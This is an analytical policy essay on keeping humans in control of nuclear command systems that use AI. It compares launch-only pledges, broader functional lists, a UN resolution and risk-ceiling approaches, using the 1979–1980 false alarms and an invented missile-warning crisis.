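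Both programs have worked as designed. The exchange grows because the product of their response ratios is greater than 1 (1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44). If A's designers had chosen a more cautious ratio of 0.8, the exchange would have ended after A's first response, because 0.8 × 1.2 is 0.96. But if B's ratio were then 1.3, the product would be 1.04 and the exchange would grow again. A does not know B's ratio, so its engineers cannot establish by testing their own program that the combination is safe.

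Standing down is also difficult. Every movement is reversible, but neither government wants to go first, because its launchers would be gathered in known garrisons while the other's were still hidden. A false missile alarm would now be much harder to dismiss, because both leaders would already think an attack more likely.

A human commander on either side could end this exchange by recognizing the exercise or telephoning the other country. A commander who approved every proposed response would only slow it down, though the delay might give the leaders time to talk. There is no public evidence that any state lets software order its nuclear forces out of their bases, so the scenario is a reason for caution about future systems.

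### The alerts of 1979 and 1980

After the false alarms of June 1980, journalists asked Pentagon officials whether a US alert could set off a "chain reaction" when Soviet duty officers detected it. According to the National Security Archive, an unnamed official would not rule this out and hoped that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

During the false alarm of 9 November 1979, ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard. Sources disagree about what the nuclear forces did. Wright says that missile crews went on heightened alert and bomber crews went to their planes. Kimball (2019) says that bomber and missile forces went on full alert. But in the report that Odom forwarded within two weeks, Defense Secretary Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that nobody had ordered a higher alert for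 any nuclear force.

Brown's account probably deserves more weight because he wrote it soon afterwards in a secret document for the president. But he had an interest in showing that the system had worked, and in 2012 the Archive was still trying to obtain the warning command's own report. Brown did identify the launches of the fighters and the command post as mistakes that called for clearer procedures.

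On 3 June 1980, the duty controller at Strategic Air Command (SAC) sent bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft and had them start their engines. The crews later shut down their engines but stayed in their aircraft, and SAC ended the alert after 33 minutes. On 6 June, SAC alerted the crews again, even though engineers were deliberately running the equipment in the configuration that had failed three days earlier. That alert lasted 17 minutes. According to the Department of Defense, no SAC aircraft taxied or took off on either day.

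These alerts show that a human order can sometimes add little. Hart and Goldwater explain that the duty officer had instructions to alert the crews on any indication of a missile attack, so although a person gave the order, the display largely determined it. SAC later gave its duty officers a judgement to make by telling them to compare the display with data directly from the sensors, under most conditions, before alerting the crews.

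On 3 June, people following a fixed procedure produced the kind of response that critics fear from software. A duty officer at the Pentagon called a threat assessment conference to close the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat, but calling the conference also triggered preparations for the Pacific Command's airborne command post to take off. Hart and Goldwater report that the aircraft took off after the warning command had confirmed that there was no attack, and stayed in the air for several hours.

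Hart and Goldwater thought starting the bombers' engines was prudent because the crews would have had very little time to escape a real attack. No bomber moved, and a nuclear strike would have required many more human decisions. The June alerts therefore support the claim that limited precautions do little harm and are easy to reverse, at least when relations are calm enough for the other side to ignore them.

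The Soviet reaction to the 1979 alarm is better evidence for keeping people in charge. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, wrote to Carter that the false alert was "fraught with a tremendous danger". According to the National Security Archive, he was especially concerned about press reports that top US leaders had not been told at the time. It is unclear whether Soviet intelligence had detected the alert, and there is no sign that Soviet forces responded. The protest suggests that a rival cares who is in charge of an alert as well as which aircraft move.

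### A commander for every change in alert

One possible compromise would let machines plan and propose movements but require a named commander to order any change in nuclear alert. Software could track which bombers were ready, find safe airfields, choose routes for launchers and calculate how long each movement would take. It could recommend dispersal as soon as a warning arrived, but no forces would move if the commander did not respond.

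The commander need not be the president. Hart and Goldwater argued that the head of SAC must have authority to take modest steps to protect the bombers. The rule should name a post that is always filled, with a deputy who can act if the commander is dead or unreachable. Command structures differ, however. Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, cites a study's prediction that Chinese nuclear orders will go directly from the Central Military Commission to launch units. China might therefore have to name a member of the commission or create a duty post with limited authority.

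A declaration could require approval from a more senior officer for more serious steps. US procedures moved in this direction after June 1980, by requiring the commander of the warning system to determine that the country was "under attack" before forces went beyond basic precautions. A declaration might let a duty officer order crews to start their engines but require a senior commander to send bombers into the air, launchers out of garrison or warheads to missiles. If a missile were stored in a canister with its warhead already attached, the senior commander would have to approve before its launcher left the garrison, because there would be no later step at which anyone else could object.

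"Any change" needs a definition, or commanders would have to approve every routine submarine patrol. Software could schedule one submarine to replace another at sea, since the number of ready weapons would stay the same. Sending out three extra submarines would need a commander's order. The rule should also cover airborne command posts. They carry no bombs, but a rival could take their departure as a sign that the government was preparing for nuclear war.

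Lowering the alert level should require an officer's order too, because an opponent who deceived the software could otherwise bring launchers back to their garrisons just before an attack. The rule should also prohibit standing instructions that leave the officer nothing to judge, such as SAC's instruction to alert crews on any sign of attack. The officer should have to check the sensor data before ordering the movement, at least when there is time.

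This rule would have caused little delay in the known US cases, because people already gave the orders within two minutes. It would also prevent the exchange between A and B from running without human decisions, even if only one adopted it. It would not stop two frightened commanders from matching each other's movements. To make that less likely, each proposal could describe what the rival would see and include the option of leaving the forces where they are.

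## One missile warning under four different declarations

In this invented crisis, a nuclear-armed state receives a missile warning during a tense dispute with a rival whose missiles would take 30 minutes to arrive. The times, numbers and procedures are also invented, but the 30-minute flight and the nine minutes left for the president are close to the US figures.

| Minute | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | A satellite registers twelve heat sources in the rival's missile fields |
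| 2 | A warning program concludes that they are missiles |
| 5 | Another program proposes sending 20 bombers into the air |
| 9 | A radar picks up three objects, not twelve |
| 13 | The president receives a ranked list of three options |
| 18 | The president asks for one option to be made ready, without ordering a launch |
| 20 | A program proposes a new target for one of the missiles in that option |
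| 22 | Last moment for the president to order a launch |
| 25 | A longer radar track shows that the three objects will fall in the ocean |
| 26 | Last moment for the state's own missiles to leave their silos |

The rival has in fact fired three missiles in an unannounced test, and the other nine heat sources are sunlight on clouds. Such a test is plausible. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction*, China reportedly gave the United States little notice of a submarine-launched missile test on 6 July 2026.

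The crisis runs once under each of four declarations:

- A launch-only pledge, in the words of the Biden–Xi statement, to maintain human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons".
- The French, British and US formula, which promises human control and involvement for "all actions critical to informing and executing" such decisions.
- A functional list that makes launch authorization, warning assessment, attack characterization, target selection, retargeting and force dispersal human-only. No state has issued one.
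- The text of General Assembly resolution 80/23, which demands "human control and oversight" over NC3 systems.

The president makes the same choices under all four declarations, and the government automates everything its declaration permits. Real governments may keep more people involved than their declarations require.

Each case also needs an assumption about how much the human has to do. The United States has restated the formula as a promise to keep a human in the loop, so the assumption for the US case is that nothing the formula covers takes effect until a person acts. France and the United Kingdom have not confirmed that reading. Su, Chernavskikh and Wan (2025), in *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, note that "human control and involvement" remains open to interpretation. The functional list also requires a person to act, although an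 officer who quickly accepts a program's answer would formally comply.

A government that wants to automate can read "oversight" in the Assembly text as supervision, so that software acts unless someone stops it. Zimbabwe (2025), which voted for the resolution, described it as a demand for "total and uncompromised human control". But that is one supporter's view, and RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus* lists the meanings of "control" and "oversight" among the unsettled questions.

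No government has explained how its declaration would apply to a crisis like this one, so the answers below are inferences from the wording, except where they mention an official statement.

### Two readings of "critical to informing and executing"

The three governments have not defined "critical", so their formula can be read in two ways. In the narrow reading, "informing" means only telling the president something, and "executing" means only firing the missile. A person has to control the briefing and the launch, but software may do all the preparation for both.

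Under the broad reading, "informing" includes everything that shapes the president's beliefs about the attack, and an action is critical if an error in it could change the president's decision or what the weapon hits.

The words "all actions" favour the broad reading. The 2022 working paper that contains the formula also refers, in a passage quoted by Su and colleagues, to procedures that give leaders "sufficient time to gather information and consider courses of action". Governments that cared about how leaders gather information probably meant "informing" to cover more than the final briefing.

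The narrow reading has some support in US practice. In March 2026 the commander of US Strategic Command said that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission and enabled the "analysis and interpretation of vast data streams", according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). Two months later the US government renewed its human-in-the-loop promise, so it evidently sees no conflict between that promise and using AI to interpret data. However, the commander was describing the whole command's work and did not say whether a person approves each interpretation.

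The broad reading is also impractical to apply strictly. It makes detection critical, since a filter that discarded a real launch would change the president's decision, but nobody can approve every heat signal. A government that adopts this reading therefore has to accept looser control over some actions, for example by approving a filter's settings in advance. It may then be tempted to accept the same looser control over the warning program.

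### Minutes 0 to 4: the alarm

At minute 0, satellite software registers the heat and alerts the duty officers. None of the four declarations prevents this, although on the broad reading of the formula, officers must have approved the software's settings beforehand. Those settings can contain important choices. The Nautilus Institute's *USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 Missile EW and NC3* (2026), which summarizes a redacted US instruction on missile warning, describes a doctrine for regional warning that accepts possible false warnings to gain more time to alert people.

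The Assembly text covers the satellite only if early warning counts as part of NC3. Su and colleagues list early warning separately from NC3 and warn that principles agreed for one may not apply to the other. US documents generally treat early warning as part of NC3. According to a brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review began its list of NC3 functions with "detection, warning, and attack characterization". The Congressional Research Service also counts early-warning radars as part of NC3. A government with a narrower definition could claim that the Assembly's demand applies only once a warning enters the command network. The rest of this run uses the US definition.

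At minute 2, the warning program compares the heat sources with earlier launches and classifies them as twelve missiles in flight. In *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*, Saltini (2025) writes that AI could speed up this vetting of possible launches, which happens before anyone informs the leadership.

A launch-only pledge lets the government send the program's conclusion straight to the president, who still decides whether to fire. India's October 2026 statement would also allow this, although the country's representative acknowledged that AI in nuclear command and control "raises real questions", according to The Tribune's *At UN, India says decision to use nuclear weapons must stay with*.

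On the narrow reading of the formula, an officer has to brief the president but may simply repeat the program's conclusion. The broad reading and the functional list both require an officer to accept the conclusion before anyone treats it as a warning of attack. Under the Assembly text, the warning goes to the president automatically unless an officer cancels it within, say, 60 seconds.

### Minute 5: the bombers

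The next program calculates that bomber bases may be under attack and proposes sending 20 bombers into the air. Only the functional list requires a commander to give the order. A launch-only pledge would let the program send them up by itself, because taking off commits no weapon to a target.

The formula does not cover the bombers on either reading. A lawyer could argue that the rival's reaction to them will inform the president's decision, but then almost any military movement would count as "informing". A government could therefore put an officer in charge of the warning and still let software respond to it in a way the rival would notice.

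The Assembly text covers the bombers, at least under the US definition of NC3. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Charter for the Centralized Direction, Management, Operation, and Technical Support* (2007) includes force management systems in NC3. But the bombers take off if the officer on duty is still studying the satellite data and does nothing.

The result could change if a declaration used "deployment" instead of "employment". Employment means use, while deployment usually means moving forces into position. GZERO Media's *Keep the nuclear codes away from that robot* paraphrases a US official as wanting AI kept away from the decision to "deploy" nuclear weapons. In a table, Su and colleagues likewise summarize the Seoul Blueprint for Action as covering decisions on nuclear weapon "deployment", although the document uses "employment". If diplomats copied "deployment" into a declaration, it might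 cover the bombers, whether or not they intended that.

### Minutes 9 to 13: three objects or twelve

At minute 9 a radar picks up three objects near the edge of its range. The tracking data is too poor to show whether they will hit the state's missile silos or fall in the ocean. A program merges the satellite and radar data, treats the other nine missiles as outside the radar's view, and reports that twelve missiles are heading for the silos.

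A launch-only pledge does not require anyone to examine that assumption. Neither does the narrow reading of the formula, because merging data counts only as preparation for the briefing. Under either, a general could tell the president in good faith that twelve missiles are coming, and the government would have kept its promise.

On the broad reading, and under the functional list, an officer has to accept the number of missiles and their likely targets, but neither text requires the officer to see the two sensors' counts separately. An officer whose screen shows only the merged total will probably accept it. If the screen also shows both counts, the officer can tell the president that radar has confirmed three objects, that nine remain unconfirmed and that nobody knows where they are going.

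The preamble of the UN General Assembly resolution expresses concern about "induced distortions in decision-making environments", which describes this merged report well. But the preamble gives the Assembly's reasons for acting and does not set a rule. An officer who could have corrected the report but didn't has still provided oversight in the weak sense.

### Minute 13: the ranked options

A planning program compares 30 responses and shows the president three. It lists a strike on the rival's silos first, then a smaller strike on a naval base, then waiting. The naval option includes a fuel depot that another program added to the target list that morning after searching satellite images.

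Adding the fuel depot is target selection, so the functional list requires a person to have approved it. The broad reading of the formula also requires approval, because the president will choose between options that include the depot. The launch-only pledge and the narrow reading let the program add the depot without approval. Under the Assembly text, the depot stays on the target list unless someone removes it.

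The functional list is weaker on the ranking. Ranking approved options does not select a target, and the president can ignore the ranking, so the government can let the program put the silo strike first and leave out the other 27 responses. None of the six entries clearly prohibits leaving responses out, although doing so is arguably binding in effect. The broad reading of the formula requires a person to approve both the ranking and the omissions, because either could change the decision.

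The resolution urges nuclear-weapon states to promise that their systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons", but the Assembly did not define "initiate". If the program displays an unprompted list of strikes with a nine-minute countdown, it has arguably initiated a decision that the president will finish. A government could reply that the missile warning initiated it.

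### Minute 20: the new target

At minute 18 the president asks for the naval option to be made ready. Two minutes later, new intelligence suggests that the rival's submarine commander has moved to a headquarters in a town 40 km inland, and a program retargets one missile from the base to the town.

The functional list requires an officer to approve the change but does not specify which officer, or whether the president has to know. A colonel could in good faith approve the town as the target at minute 20, and the president, unaware of the change, could authorize a strike on the naval base at minute 22.

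The narrow reading of the formula does not cover the program's change to the missile's assignment. The change does not count as "executing" a decision, because the president has not made one, or as "informing" the president, because the program does not update the briefing. The broad reading does cover it, because the change alters what the weapon will hit.

Under a launch-only pledge, the government can argue that the president still controls whether to use the weapon. But it is less clear that the president controls "the decision" if the missile flies to a town the president never considered. Under the Assembly text, an officer has two minutes to notice the change of target and reverse it.

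### Minutes 22 to 26: the order and the launch

All four declarations require a human to authorize the launch at minute 22, explicitly in the launch-only pledge and the functional list, and implicitly in the formula. The resolution is less clear, because its ban on systems that "autonomously initiate" a decision could let a program complete a decision that a human started. Suppose the president says "launch if the radar confirms it" and leaves the room. The president has initiated the decision, but the program determines whether the condition is met. The functional list would prevent this, because judging whether the attack is real is a separate human-only function.

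If the president orders a launch, software composes the message and chooses the channels, and missile crews check the codes and fire. The launch-only pledge covers none of these steps, and neither does the functional list, because execution is not one of its six functions. A government could replace the crews with software that fires when it receives a valid code without breaking any promise on its list. The drafters would need to add execution as a seventh function.

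The formula works better here because it includes the word "executing". Even on the narrow reading, a crew has to fire the missiles. Software may choose the channels that carry the order, but the narrow reading is least convincing on this point, since a crew cannot execute an order it never receives. On the broad reading, officers would have to approve the routing rules in advance. Under the Assembly text, the software may fire the missiles while an officer watches, and the officer can intervene only until the missiles leave their silos.

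### The results compared

In the table, "machine" means software may act without anyone watching, and "watched" means it may act unless a person stops it. "Human" means nothing takes effect until a person acts. "Settings" means people must approve the software's rules in advance.

| Step | Launch-only pledge | Formula, narrow reading | Formula, broad reading | Functional list | Assembly text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
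| Detection | Machine | Machine | Settings | Machine | Watched |
| Warning assessment | Machine | Machine | Human | Human | Watched |
| Force dispersal | Machine | Machine | Machine | Human | Watched |
| Attack characterization | Machine | Machine | Human | Human | Watched |
| Briefing the president | Machine | Human | Human | Machine | Watched |
| Target selection | Machine | Machine | Human | Human | Watched |
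| Ranking of options | Machine | Machine | Human | Machine | Watched |
| Retargeting | Machine, but disputable | Machine | Human | Human | Watched |
| Launch authorization | Human | Human | Human | Human | Human |
| Routing of the order | Machine | Machine | Settings | Machine | Watched |
| Firing the missiles | Machine | Human | Human | Machine | Watched |

Governments have confirmed very little of this. The Biden–Xi statement supports the "human" entry for launch authorization in the first column, and the word "executing" supports the "human" entries for firing the missiles in the two formula columns. The other entries in those columns are inferences, including every "machine", since no government has announced that it would let software perform these tasks. The Congressional Research Service finds it unclear whether China and the United States have taken any steps in line with their 2024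 statement.

The Assembly text has the widest scope. It applies to all eleven steps but requires a human act at only one. On the narrow reading, the formula applies to three steps and requires a human act at each. Section 1638 of the US defense act for fiscal year 2025 is narrower still, because its clause on "positive human actions" covers only execution. But that clause would stop software from firing the missiles at minute 24, which the Assembly text would allow under supervision.

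Supervision has some value, because an officer watching at minute 9 might notice that the radar shows three objects and correct the report. The launch-only pledge does not require anyone to be watching. But the officer would have to catch the merged count, the takeoff of the bombers and the new target within 15 minutes, and any the officer missed would take effect. If officers had to act on all eleven steps, as Zimbabwe's phrase implies, the warning system would stop working at the first step.

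The functional list and the broad reading of the formula give similar results in the middle of the crisis. They differ mainly in that the list covers the bombers, while the formula covers the briefing, the ranking and the launch. The formula's extra protection is less secure, because a government can switch to the narrow reading during a crisis without changing its declaration. A government with a functional list would have to break or rewrite it to let software assess the warning.

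In all five columns, software detects the heat and chooses the channels for the order, even where people have to approve its settings. It would probably also help look after the bombers, such as by finding an engine fault at minute 6 and proposing a replacement aircraft. Presenters at the Federation of American Scientists workshop were less worried about AI outputs that people can check without time pressure. People could check most engine faults that way, but not the merged missile count at minute 9.

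US doctrine places maintenance under force management, so under the US definition the Assembly's demand for control and oversight also covers the maintenance program. A government could reasonably meet that demand by reviewing the maintenance program's records monthly. The resolution sets no stricter standard for the program that gives the president the number of incoming missiles.

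## Launch-only pledge or longer list: the arguments

Supporters of a launch-only pledge may agree that warning and targeting matter, but argue that a short promise is better because rival states won't make and keep a longer one. Supporters of a functional list can accept this and still object that a false report is more likely to cause war than a machine that orders a launch.

### The case for a launch-only pledge

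Launch authorization is easier to define than the other functions because one person or committee decides, and an order either exists or doesn't. Warning assessment has no clear boundary with the filtering that sensors do continuously.

US politicians also seem to find the launch decision the easiest part to agree on. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the defense act for fiscal year 2027, which would ban the use of AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Most of the AI text came from a Democratic bill, and the Republican majority accepted it, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The committee left out a ban on AI for nuclear targeting that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed earlier that month. Congress had apparently not settled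 the final text by 22 October, when the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still urged it to include robust limits.

The line is less clear than it first appears. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Herbert Lin, a Stanford researcher on security and technology, imagines a command chain that is automated from the sensor data to a high-confidence recommendation for the national leader. A human is technically in the loop because the leader still decides, but the leader has no other information on which to base the decision.

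Even short texts can differ in what they cover. Congress Docket's *A bill to provide for limitations on the use of artificial intelligence* summarizes a bill by Senator Elissa Slotkin as forbidding AI to "execute" a nuclear launch. MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use* describes the same bill as forbidding AI to authorize one. Different people perform those two acts. A launch-only pledge is still the clearest option, but it needs more than one sentence to be clear.

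Another argument for the short pledge is that rival governments already accept human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. China endorsed this principle in 2024, and Pakistan has supported it in a submission to the UN. India had no clear official position on AI and nuclear weapons in October 2025, according to Su and colleagues, but it endorsed the principle at the UN in 2026. Su and colleagues also regard human control as an implicit norm among the five NPT nuclear-weapon states. They quote the commander of Russia's Strategic Rocket Forces, who said in December 2024 that replacing a human in this decision was "currently impractical". By contrast, no nuclear-armed state voted for the General Assembly's wider demand.

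The Russian commander's "currently" suggests that this agreement might not last. His reason was that the AI his forces were introducing, even for routine tasks, was not yet fully studied, and that could change. A state can also promise more than its rivals do, as France, the United Kingdom and the United States have done since 2022. Human-only warning assessment mainly protects a state from its own faulty software, whether or not other states adopt it. Lin likewise thinks governments can manage the risks of their own systems through self-restraint much better than they can negotiate limits on each other's. Rivals' attitudes are therefore a strong reason to keep a joint text short, but a weak reason for a state to promise nothing more on its own.

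A launch-only pledge also gives up little military capability. Lin writes that no one has seriously proposed letting a computer decide to launch. Lowther and McGiffin's automatic mode is arguably an exception, but no government is known to have adopted it, and an automated threat seems to have only modest bargaining value.

A longer list would restrict software in areas where governments expect to benefit from it. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank ORF, reproduces Alice Saltini's comparison of the US, Chinese and Russian debates. In all three countries, people discuss AI as a way to improve early warning, command decisions and targeting. The Russian debate also includes using AI to help plan retaliation.

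The drawbacks of a list depend on what it forbids. If software may still supply data and draft proposals, most of the uses in Saltini's comparison remain possible. But the state loses the minutes an officer needs to act, and it may be unable to act at all if no officer survives. A delay of a few minutes, as in the US false alarms of 1979 and 1980, is acceptable in most crises but dangerous if a missile comes from a nearby submarine.

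Finally, no system known to be in service would violate a launch-only pledge, with the possible exception of Russia's Perimeter. A state that declared a broad list could immediately be accused of violating it. US Strategic Command, for example, already calls AI integral to its mission. But a pledge that changes nothing about existing systems gives a rival little new reassurance, and it leaves the state free to automate its warning assessment later. Avoiding an immediate breach matters most to a government that has not yet checked how much of its command system depends on software.

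### The case for a functional list

The main argument for a longer list is that earlier steps can settle the outcome before anyone asks the leader to decide. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a president would order a launch in 30% of cases after hearing that 200 missiles were heading for the country's silos, but in only 1% after hearing that one sensor had reported a few unidentified objects. If the real gap is similar, the program that writes the report can change the chance of a launch about thirtyfold, even though a human makes every launch decision.

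A defender of the launch-only pledge can answer that leaders do not have to believe what they hear. Boris Yeltsin did not launch after the Norwegian rocket alarm of 1995. But that is weak evidence of how a leader would act in a severe crisis, since Russia's relations with the West were fairly calm at the time.

Defenders of the launch-only pledge can also point out that human staff shape reports, so a longer list may only move influence from programmers to colonels. This is true, and no list prevents a colonel from making a bad assessment. The benefit of a longer list depends on whether people at separate posts make mistakes more independently than software does. In June 1980 the command posts received different numbers, which helped officers recognize the fault. If a single program had reconciled the numbers first, every post would have seen the same false attack.

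Supporters of a list also argue that vague wording lets states mean different things by the same promise. This is why Tianjiao Jiang wants China and the United States to agree on a definition of "meaningful human control". If two governments both promise that only humans will assess warnings of an attack, they at least agree that the promise covers warning assessment.

Each function on a longer list would also need a definition. "Target selection" has at least three meanings, and a list of six functions gives negotiators six definitions to argue over instead of one. Governments sometimes sign a text because it is vague. Biden and Xi could affirm human control without discussing their warning systems, and a demand for definitions might have left them with no statement at all. But defining each function lets negotiators discover their disagreements while they can still change the text, when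 a vague text may leave them hidden until a crisis.

A list also gives officials specific requirements to build and test against, which a general promise of "human control" does not. For example, an engineer can design a system so that no warning reaches the president until a named officer has recorded an assessment. Testers can then leave the officer's chair empty, feed in false data or cut off a sensor, and see whether the warning reaches the president anyway.

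The Senate committee's draft is one example of such requirements, although it covers autonomous weapons in general. Systems would have to let operators intervene or stop them, give operators adequate monitoring data, and keep records of the data and logic behind each target. The Pentagon would also have to keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

A government could put similar rules in classified requirements and publish just a launch-only pledge. That would protect its secrets and might serve its engineers equally well. But officials can drop an unpublished rule without anyone outside the government noticing. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association argued in July 2026 that even national policies and executive orders are inadequate, because governments can change them.

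Rules also need people to enforce them. The Senate committee wants the Pentagon's operational testing office to check these systems, but the latest Pentagon budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, the Arms Control Association reports.

### Problems in drafting a list

Lawyers often treat a list as complete, so naming some functions as human-only may imply permission to automate the rest. The list of six functions, for example, leaves out execution, and a government could cite the omission as permission to automate it. Similarly, if the Senate committee's draft becomes law without Gillibrand's targeting ban, a Pentagon lawyer could argue that Congress considered the ban and chose to allow AI in nuclear targeting.

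This objection applies even more strongly to a launch-only pledge, which names one function and omits all the others. Drafters of either text can add a sentence saying that omitting a function does not permit automating it. They could also require a human for any unlisted act that might change the leader's decision or the weapon's target. That rule would close the gaps, but somebody would have to judge which acts "might change" a decision, which is the same difficulty as deciding which are "critical". The disclaimer alone is weaker but harder to misread.

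Lists also become outdated as systems change. If a state stores its warheads apart from its missiles, a rule that only people may mount the warheads is a strong safeguard. Once the state keeps complete weapons in sealed canisters, the rule protects very little, even though nobody has broken it. *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Saltini and Pan, 2024) makes a similar objection to prescriptions in general, arguing that fixed rules do not evolve with technology and create a false sense of security.

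Judgements change more slowly than equipment. Officers assessed missile warnings in 1979 and still do, though with different computers. Drafters can therefore name the judgements in the main text and put details, such as which sensors an officer must be able to see, in an annex that the state reviews every few years. But a review also lets a government weaken its promise quietly. The United States removed the phrase "all actions critical to" from its formula between 2022 and 2026, and outsiders cannot tell whether it meant to change anything. A state could reduce this problem by announcing and explaining each change several months before it takes effect.

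A list that existing systems already break may do more harm than no list. Suppose a state declares attack characterization human-only, and two years later a leaked contract reveals that software has been identifying the attacker all along. Rivals would then doubt the state's promise about launch too, even though the contract did not concern launch. They would probably have to rely on such leaks because, as ORF notes, states keep the development and integration of these systems opaque.

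To avoid this, a government has to audit its systems before it publishes anything. Su and colleagues recommend that independent fail-safe reviews, like the one the United States conducted in 2022, consider technical failures of AI models. Such a review could also record where software already makes binding judgements. The government could then change those systems, declare them temporary exceptions or leave their functions off its list. Declaring an exception would be embarrassing and might help an opponent find a weak point, but rivals would have less reason to think the government had lied.

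### What an outsider could check

Lin considers international limits on AI in nuclear command "fundamentally unverifiable". In earlier arms control, states could use satellites to see rivals building submarines and missile silos, but AI development takes place indoors. Lin expects verification to remain daunting even with highly intrusive inspections, because inspectors cannot know what a computer is doing without seeing the code it is actually running, and a determined government could disguise that code's purpose fairly easily.

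Lin's main concern is agreements to give up AI that would help a state destroy its rival's forces. His conclusion still holds for a human-only declaration, even though that covers what people do and inspectors can watch people. Inspectors at an exercise might see an officer confirm a warning, but the software could stop requiring that confirmation the next day. The six functions differ only in how much partial evidence an outsider could get. The entries in the table are inferences from how each function works.

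| Function | What an outsider might see | What would stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Launch authorization | Published chain of command; leaders taking part in exercises | A secret automatic mode or standing order |
| Warning assessment | Staffed warning centers; records of past false alarms | Whether officers judge the evidence or only confirm the software's verdict |
| Attack characterization | Published procedures, but little else | How the software arrived at the attacker, number and targets |
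| Target selection | Rules for approval and legal review | The target list and who or what drafted it |
| Retargeting | Almost nothing, since a missile looks the same whatever its target | Every change |
| Force dispersal | Movements of aircraft, launchers and submarines in port, and their timing | Who or what gave the order |

An outsider cannot rule out a secret automatic launch mode any more easily than a secret warning program, so the difficulty of verification does not favour the launch-only pledge over the longer list. It is a reason to expect less from every declaration.

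Force dispersal is the easiest function to observe, although most declarations omit it. Mobile launchers that repeatedly left their garrisons within seconds of a rival's movements would at least raise suspicion of automation. States could also make promises about the movements themselves. Su and colleagues suggest rules of behaviour for military AI and cite the 1972 US–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea as one model. If two states promised to announce large dispersal exercises in advance, each could use satellites to look for violations without needing to know anything about the other's software.

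Some proposals would provide partial evidence about the less visible functions. Kimball wants nuclear-armed states to report regularly on the AI tools in their command systems, and on how they reduce the risks, to a standing group of governmental experts. He also wants AI for early warning to remain physically disconnected from launch authority. A physical gap is easier to inspect than code, but an inspector would have to see the whole network to rule out other connections, and no state is likely to allow that.

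Numbers might be easier to share. In 1980 Hart and Goldwater published the number of conferences US officers had held on possible missile threats. A state could publish such figures every year, along with how often officers rejected the software's assessment. A rival could compare the figures with its own test launches, some of which should have raised alarms. The state could still falsify its figures, but it would have to keep them consistent with events others had seen.

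Staff inside the system could also reveal a breach, including one that no foreign inspector would find. MeriTalk reports that Senator Adam Schiff's HALO Act would protect personnel who report misuse of military AI and give them confidential channels for their reports. Such disclosures help only if staff can make them safely and somebody outside the chain of command can act on them.

### A ceiling on the risk of accidental launch

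Saltini and Pan would limit the risk of an accident instead of assigning functions to people. They borrow the method from nuclear power regulation. US regulators at first required particular safety features without calculating how likely each kind of accident was. A 1975 study began to estimate those probabilities, and by 1986 the regulator had set a benchmark that a large radioactive release should happen less than once in a million years of reactor operation. This approach gives the operator some freedom in how to meet the goal.

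Saltini and Pan suggest that states might agree to keep the risk of an accidental nuclear launch below 1 in 10 million a year. Soviet designers set themselves a similar goal for unauthorized launches.

Analysts would use an event tree, a diagram that follows a fault through each safeguard that might stop it. In Saltini and Pan's example, an AI system "hallucinates", meaning it generates false data about a threat. Other systems may correct the data, or operators may check it against the original warning data. If both safeguards fail, the false data leads to recommendations for a strike. The table extends this example with invented numbers and a final step in which the leader decides.

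| Step | Officers can see the original sensor data | Officers see only the program's output |
|---|---|---|
| The program invents an attack | Once in 10 years | Once in 10 years |
| Other systems fail to correct it | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Officers fail to notice | 1 in 100 | 1 in 2 |
| The leader orders a launch | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Resulting risk of accidental launch | 1 in 100 million a year | 1 in 2 million a year |

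Both arrangements keep an officer in the loop, but the second has five times the permitted risk. The method can therefore show when a human role adds almost nothing. It would also let a state automate a step if that made an accident less likely, and it applies to any technology.

The numbers are hard to find because nobody can count how often presidents act on false warnings. If the chance in the last step were 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000, even the better arrangement would only just meet the ceiling. A good safety record does not help much either. Having nuclear missiles for 65 years without an accidental launch rules out, with 95% confidence, only a risk above about 4.5% a year. Showing from experience alone that the risk was below 1 in 10 million a year would take about 30 million years without an accident.

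Saltini and Pan acknowledge the technique's limits, especially for human and organizational failures. They also accept that states may be unable to quantify the risk with confidence, or may find it too high even at its lowest achievable level. They believe trying would still be worthwhile because it would show that promises of human control are inadequate.

That last step doesn't follow if the calculation fails for lack of data. An unknown risk is a reason to keep safeguards that plausibly help, and nuclear regulators have kept some fixed requirements because they can't always define measurable goals. If the ceiling were a public pledge, rivals also couldn't check the calculation, and the pledge wouldn't identify who is responsible for each judgement. The ceiling is probably more useful inside a government for comparing two designs, because an error in an estimate used for both matters less.

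### Sorting uses of AI by risk

Lin gives six conditions that make a use of AI in nuclear forces less risky:

- Mistakes have minor consequences.
- Companies are pursuing the same or a similar application.
- People have enough time to review the output.
- They can compare it with a clear right answer.
- The rest of the system can work without the AI.
- An independent mechanism can limit the damage if the AI fails.

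Software that predicts when aircraft parts will wear out probably meets all six. A program that assesses missile warnings does much worse. A mistake could start a war, officers have only minutes to review the output, and nobody may know the right answer until the missiles land or fail to appear. How well targeting software does depends on when planners use it. Lin considers it less risky for target choices made in advance, which people can examine carefully, than for choices made in real time.

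These conditions help with uses of AI that a list of command functions would not mention. Lin thinks AI could strengthen human control by flagging concerns about staff who handle nuclear weapons or by recognizing authorized people from the way they walk. A blanket ban on AI in nuclear command might rule out both uses.

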